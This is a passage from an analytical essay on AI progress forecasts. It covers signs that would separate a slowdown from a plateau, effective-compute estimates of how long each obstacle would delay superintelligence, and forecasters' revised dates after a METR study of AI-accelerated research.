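### Signs that would separate the two

Each obstacle should leave its own traces, and some of them would appear long before the index had been flat for several years.

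| Friction | Sign of a slowdown | Sign of a plateau | Who holds the data | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | New data costs more, but skills learned from it still carry over | New data improves only the task it was made for | AI companies and their data suppliers | One or two model generations |
| Chips, power and money | Rising cost per index point; training runs grow more slowly | The largest runs stop growing for years and efficiency stalls too | Chipmakers and cloud companies, partly in public accounts | Each quarter |
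| Harder research | Each doubling of efficiency takes somewhat longer | Efficiency stands still although research effort keeps growing | AI companies | 6–12 months |
| Slow experiments | Falling output per experiment, offset by more experiments | Output per experiment falls faster than their number grows | AI companies | Months |
| Missing idea | More compute raises scores by less than before | Flat scores despite much more compute, at several companies | AI companies, then the public on release | 1–2 years |
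| Evaluation | Work that people must judge improves later than checkable work | Gains confined to checkable tasks | Customers and independent evaluators | 1 year to several |
| Deliberate restraint | Pauses that end when specific repairs are finished | Enforced limits on every leading developer, covering algorithms as well | Governments and AI companies | At once for the rule, later for compliance |

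Rising training costs alone don't indicate a slowdown, because they also rise when progress is fast. If spending grows 2.5-fold while the index gains 15 points, each point raises the cost by about 6%. In a slowdown, the same growth in spending might bring only 7.5 points, so each point would raise the cost by 13%. In a plateau, the index would stay flat even as spending rose.

The quickest test is to train a model with much more computing power. The index usually rises 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, so a run ten times as large as the last should add about 15 points, even without better algorithms. A gain of 8 points would suggest a slowdown. A gain of 1 point would be alarming, because the shortfall is far larger than the usual scatter between models. Companies should compare the result with their own earlier models, because the gain from extra compute varied by a factor of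 about 1.7 among the three Llama model families that Ho and colleagues examined.

A single bad result isn't enough to show a plateau. Anyone who applied this test to pretraining alone in 2024 would have seen signs of a plateau just as general progress was speeding up. Such signs are much stronger evidence if longer reinforcement learning and more thinking time also stop helping, and if a second company finds the same, since one company may have made a mistake in its training run.

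Output per experiment can mislead in the other direction, because it can fall while the total number of improvements rises. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a year and 20 of them lead to improvements in its next model. With AI's help it runs 5,000, and 50 lead to improvements. Each experiment is now half as productive on average, but the company has 2.5 times as many improvements. If only 15 of the 5,000 had led to improvements, automation would no longer be making up for the growing difficulty of finding them.

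It is harder than it sounds to tell whether gains are confined to checkable tasks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, which fits the worry about evaluation. But the fourth, which showed no acceleration, also consists of problems that a program can mark. Models get only five attempts at these problems and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for those conditions. Gains may therefore be limited by what developers choose to train for, which they can change. A fair test needs both tasks that nobody has trained for and tasks that people have to judge.

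The price of renting AI chips is a weak but public sign of a plateau. According to Todd, it used to fall about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in four months in early 2026. If models stopped improving while factories kept delivering chips, the price would probably fall faster than it used to. That fall could be delayed, though, if companies were still finding new uses for existing models.

### What companies know first

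Before a large training run, developers usually train a series of smaller models and use them to predict how well the large one will do. So they learn within days or weeks of a run whether it met expectations, while outsiders may wait months for the model's release or never see it. Companies also know how many experiments they ran, how many helped, and how much computing power it takes to reach a given score this year compared with last. On Forethought's podcast, Tillman and Davidson discussed the case for making such data public.

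Companies understandably keep some results secret, because a rival could save a lot of money by learning that an approach had failed, and a company that needs investors won't want to announce a disappointing run. But they could publish some useful figures that reveal little about their methods, such as the ratio of actual to predicted gain for each large run, or the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score at a fixed size of run. They could date their index scores by when training finished instead of when the model came out. They could also give independent evaluators more sensitive records, such as the success rate of experiments, as Anthropic did with METR, but with fewer redactions in the public version.

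*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the three main companies have safety thresholds for an acceleration in AI progress, and tests these thresholds by fitting a trend line to each company's benchmark scores. It notes that a benchmark can be informative about the rate of progress even if it misses important abilities. The same trend lines would show a slowdown, if companies had to report one.

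Companies would have to agree on what rate of progress counts as normal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two possible baselines: 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic indicated in earlier versions of its policy, and 2024 alone, which OpenAI indicates. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.35 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Progress could therefore slow by 40% from its recent pace and still be faster than the earlier trend. A company that reports only whether it is above or below its baseline could hide a substantial slowdown without saying anything false.

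## How far does each answer move the date of superintelligence?

The number of years that a slowdown costs depends on how far away superintelligence is, and the simplest way to express that distance is in effective compute. At the recent rate of 11.25-fold a year, a thousandfold rise takes

ln 1,000 / ln 11.25 = 2.9 years.

Genewein and colleagues think a rise of about that size is possible by the end of the decade if no major blocker appears. That rise would take 4.6 years if investment stopped growing and 17 years if only hardware improved.

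| What happens | Yearly growth in effective compute | Thousandfold rise | Millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace of progress in algorithms | 34-fold | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| The recent trend continues | 11.25-fold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Training data stops improving | 6.5-fold | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| Investment stops growing | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75-fold | 5.2 years | 10.5 years |
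| Only hardware improves | 1.5-fold | 17 years | 34 years |

The third row assumes that better data accounts for half of the gains usually credited to algorithms.

Holding investment level would delay superintelligence by 1.7 years if superintelligence needs a thousand times today's effective compute, and by 3.5 years if it needs a million times. A five-year plateau would add about five years in either case, though developers might recover some of that time afterwards if they had kept installing chips. A slowdown that starts later causes a shorter delay. If investment levelled off two years from now, effective compute would already have grown 127-fold, and the thousandfold rise would come only six months late.

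Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence needs, or whether any amount would be enough without a new idea. Even for AGI, people have had to guess from indirect evidence, such as the computing power of the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also tries extrapolating revenue. The leading AI companies' revenue was then about $20 billion a year. If it kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI, and revenue trends change often.

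### If computing power grows more slowly

The table treats algorithms and investment as separate, which is probably too optimistic. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve only because researchers get more computing power for experiments. In their model, after an adjustment period,

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of computing power.

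Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute grows by 1%, and r is the returns to research effort. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model k was constant. If k stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. For example, suppose time horizons double every four months while computing power grows fourfold a year. If computing power then grew only twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons would double every eight months.

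This makes the delay much longer if investment stays level. Computing power would then grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, or 31% as fast on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 9.3 years, twice as long as in the table.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within them. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained its larger Llama models on no more data than the smaller ones. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

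They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which computing power grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The date at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. The date for an 80% success rate moved seven years later. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

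These dates are already outdated. If the trend in METR's November results continues, the leading models will go from week-long to month-long tasks by the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection starts. The delay would then affect only longer tasks. The proportional rule could still be right, but it leaves out automated researchers. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop working if AI labour began to drive progress by itself.

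### Models in which AI speeds up research

The AI Futures Project's model includes that feedback. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The forecast originally depended on the time horizon an Automated Coder would have, which nobody knew. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speedup and estimate how quickly the result doubles. Going from twice as fast to three times as fast is one doubling, and going from three to five times as fast is the next. Their dates hardly changed in August, but they felt somewhat more confident.

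METR's study appeared less than three months later. The AI Futures Project reads it as implying that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that at under 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that an AI company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers without AI, in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They reach this date in several ways.

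| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in productivity gains reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the productivity gain per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. At least two rows use staff's estimates of their own productivity, which METR considers very weak evidence. The last row keeps only the runs that had predicted something close to what METR found, so it relies on unlikely results from a model that had just made a large mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mistake but came to no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May, the date moved later.

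The full model includes one friction outside research itself. Computing power and human labour grow more slowly in the model's later years, the AI Futures Project explains in a reply to a reader. The forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and the trend lines can't account for an obstacle that hasn't started to slow AI yet, such as a missing idea.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates that extrapolating the acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year if each gain helps produce the next. But faster research uses up easy discoveries faster, so AI would have to speed up researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace, and whether it can depends largely on r.

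### After AI has taken over the research

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, based on work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the day AI can do all AI research. It gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At a growth rate of 11.25-fold a year, three years of progress multiply effective compute by about 1,400, so the first case would bring the thousandfold rise within a year without additional chips. If the supply of chips kept growing, progress would be even faster.

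The full paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, describes what a millionfold gain might look like, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. A company might start with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. It would end with 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

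The model accounts for research getting harder and for an upper limit on software efficiency. That limit is largely Davidson's guess, based on interviews about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. In a comment on the paper, he accepts that the uncertainty is far larger than the model allows for, which would make very large explosions more likely. The paper also expresses little confidence in its specific numbers.

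It leaves out anything that delays the start. If a shortage of good research data postpones full automation by three years, superintelligence also comes three years later, however fast the explosion is once it starts.

### Who changed their dates in November

METR's study led several well-known forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He had been changing his mind for three months, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics.

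Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the study as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. Capability scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and AI contributed much more research labour than he would have expected from a rise of that size. These results don't show that labour could keep replacing experiments at several times today's pace. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could eventually limit progress, and he is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project is.

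Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility. Naam still thinks AI is far less capable in real research than forecasts assume. He cites an analysis by Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

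These changes of mind rest largely on one study of one company, so they don't independently confirm one another. METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.3 than 2, many of these forecasters will have to move their dates later.

### Dates for AGI and dates for superintelligence

Some of the widest gaps between forecasts arise because the forecasts are for different milestones. Patel also recorded a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. They mainly disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The table compares their answers with other forecasts, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, and Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

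| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI: better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
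| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |

All of these milestones fall short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, which requires AI to beat tens of thousands of experts working together. The first four rows concern AGI, and the rest describe something between AGI and superintelligence, though Patel calls his milestone superintelligence. Superintelligence may follow soon after these milestones if many copies of an expert-level AI work well together. But even two definitions of general AI have forecast dates more than four years apart on Metaculus.

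The institute's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the experts' median estimate of that chance was 80%. AGI therefore has roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the unconditional median is later. The experts answered in April and May, before METR's study. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

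Part of the remaining disagreement is about how much frictions will slow progress. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to outrun diminishing returns and the wait for experiments. Toby Ord expects growth in computing power to slow from 2027. If investment levelled off immediately, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would come 1.7 years late if algorithms kept improving as before, and more than six years late under the proportional rule. So even if Ord is right about computing power, the delay could be short or long.

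Naam's objection has two parts, and the second could delay superintelligence much more than the first. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on the capability index give tasks 33 to 41 times as long. If both measures doubled every four months, real research would be less than two years behind the benchmarks. But Naam also finds that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly. Getting from 16 minutes to a working month requires just over nine doublings, which would take about three years at four months each, or more than nine years at a year each.

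Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects none of the frictions to slow AI soon. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years and finds another ten years of progress reasonably likely. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but points out that it also gets more investment. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's forecast, which gives a one-in-three chance, unless development slows, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

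The panel's experts, Metaculus users and Erdil may have their own frictions in mind, but we can't tell from a date alone. Forecasters could help by giving a second date that assumes, for instance, that investment in chips stops growing in 2028. This could reveal large disagreements between people who give the same median date.

### How small risks add up

A person can think that AI will probably get past every obstacle and still have to expect a plateau. Suppose each of the seven bottlenecks had a 10% chance of causing one before superintelligence, independently of the others. The chance of at least one plateau would be

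1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%.

With a 5% chance each, it would be 30%. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has reliable estimates for the separate obstacles.

The chance of a plateau depends a good deal on how often the seven obstacles occur together. It would be 10% if they always did and 70% if no two ever did. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, because some causes, such as a collapse in investment, affect several obstacles at once.

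Suppose such a collapse has a 10% chance of happening and would raise each obstacle's chance of causing a plateau from 5% to 55%. Every obstacle still has a 10% chance overall (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05), but the chance of at least one plateau falls from 52% to 37%. The chance that three or more obstacles cause a plateau together rises from under 3% to about 9%. A plateau would then be less likely but harder to end, since removing one cause would leave the others.

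Overcoming one obstacle can also help overcome others. AI that became much better at research might find ways to learn from less data, design better tests and use a fixed supply of chips more efficiently. A long legal pause could instead keep another obstacle from arising, because AI held at its present level may never become too advanced for people to judge its work.

### Why the median can mislead

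If a plateau is about as likely as not, the possible dates form two groups. Superintelligence arrives fairly soon if nothing stops progress, and may take decades if something does. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2028 to the end of 2032 without a plateau, and that with one it can't arrive before 2038 and takes another ten years after that on average.

| Chance of a plateau | Median date | Chance of arrival by the end of 2032 |
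|---|---|---|
| 20% | Early 2031 | 80% |
| 40% | Early 2032 | 60% |
| 48% | Late 2032 | 52% |
| 52% | Mid-2038 | 48% |
| 60% | Late 2039 | 40% |

In every row, any single year from 2028 to 2032 is more likely than any later one. But raising the chance of a plateau from 48% to 52% would move the median by almost six years. In real forecasts, the probabilities change more gradually from year to year than in this example, so the medians jump less, but they still move most when they fall in a period with little probability.

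Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, although his median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation may require more than expert-level thinking, so the two forecasts aren't for exactly the same thing. Still, someone who heard only "2040" might conclude that nothing much could happen this decade.

The late dates are also spread out because a year of slow growth covers much less of the distance to superintelligence than a year of fast growth. If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by less than a year. At 1.5-fold a year, the same error moves it by almost six years. Forecasters who expect growth to slow in the 2030s should therefore be much less certain about dates after the slowdown than about dates before it.

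Genewein and colleagues likewise warn that a mean or median may be little use for decisions when growth is exponential or faster. The chance of arrival by each of a few fixed dates is more informative. In the example, raising the chance of a plateau from 48% to 52% lowers the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2032 by only four percentage points, which is a much better measure of how little the forecaster's view has changed.
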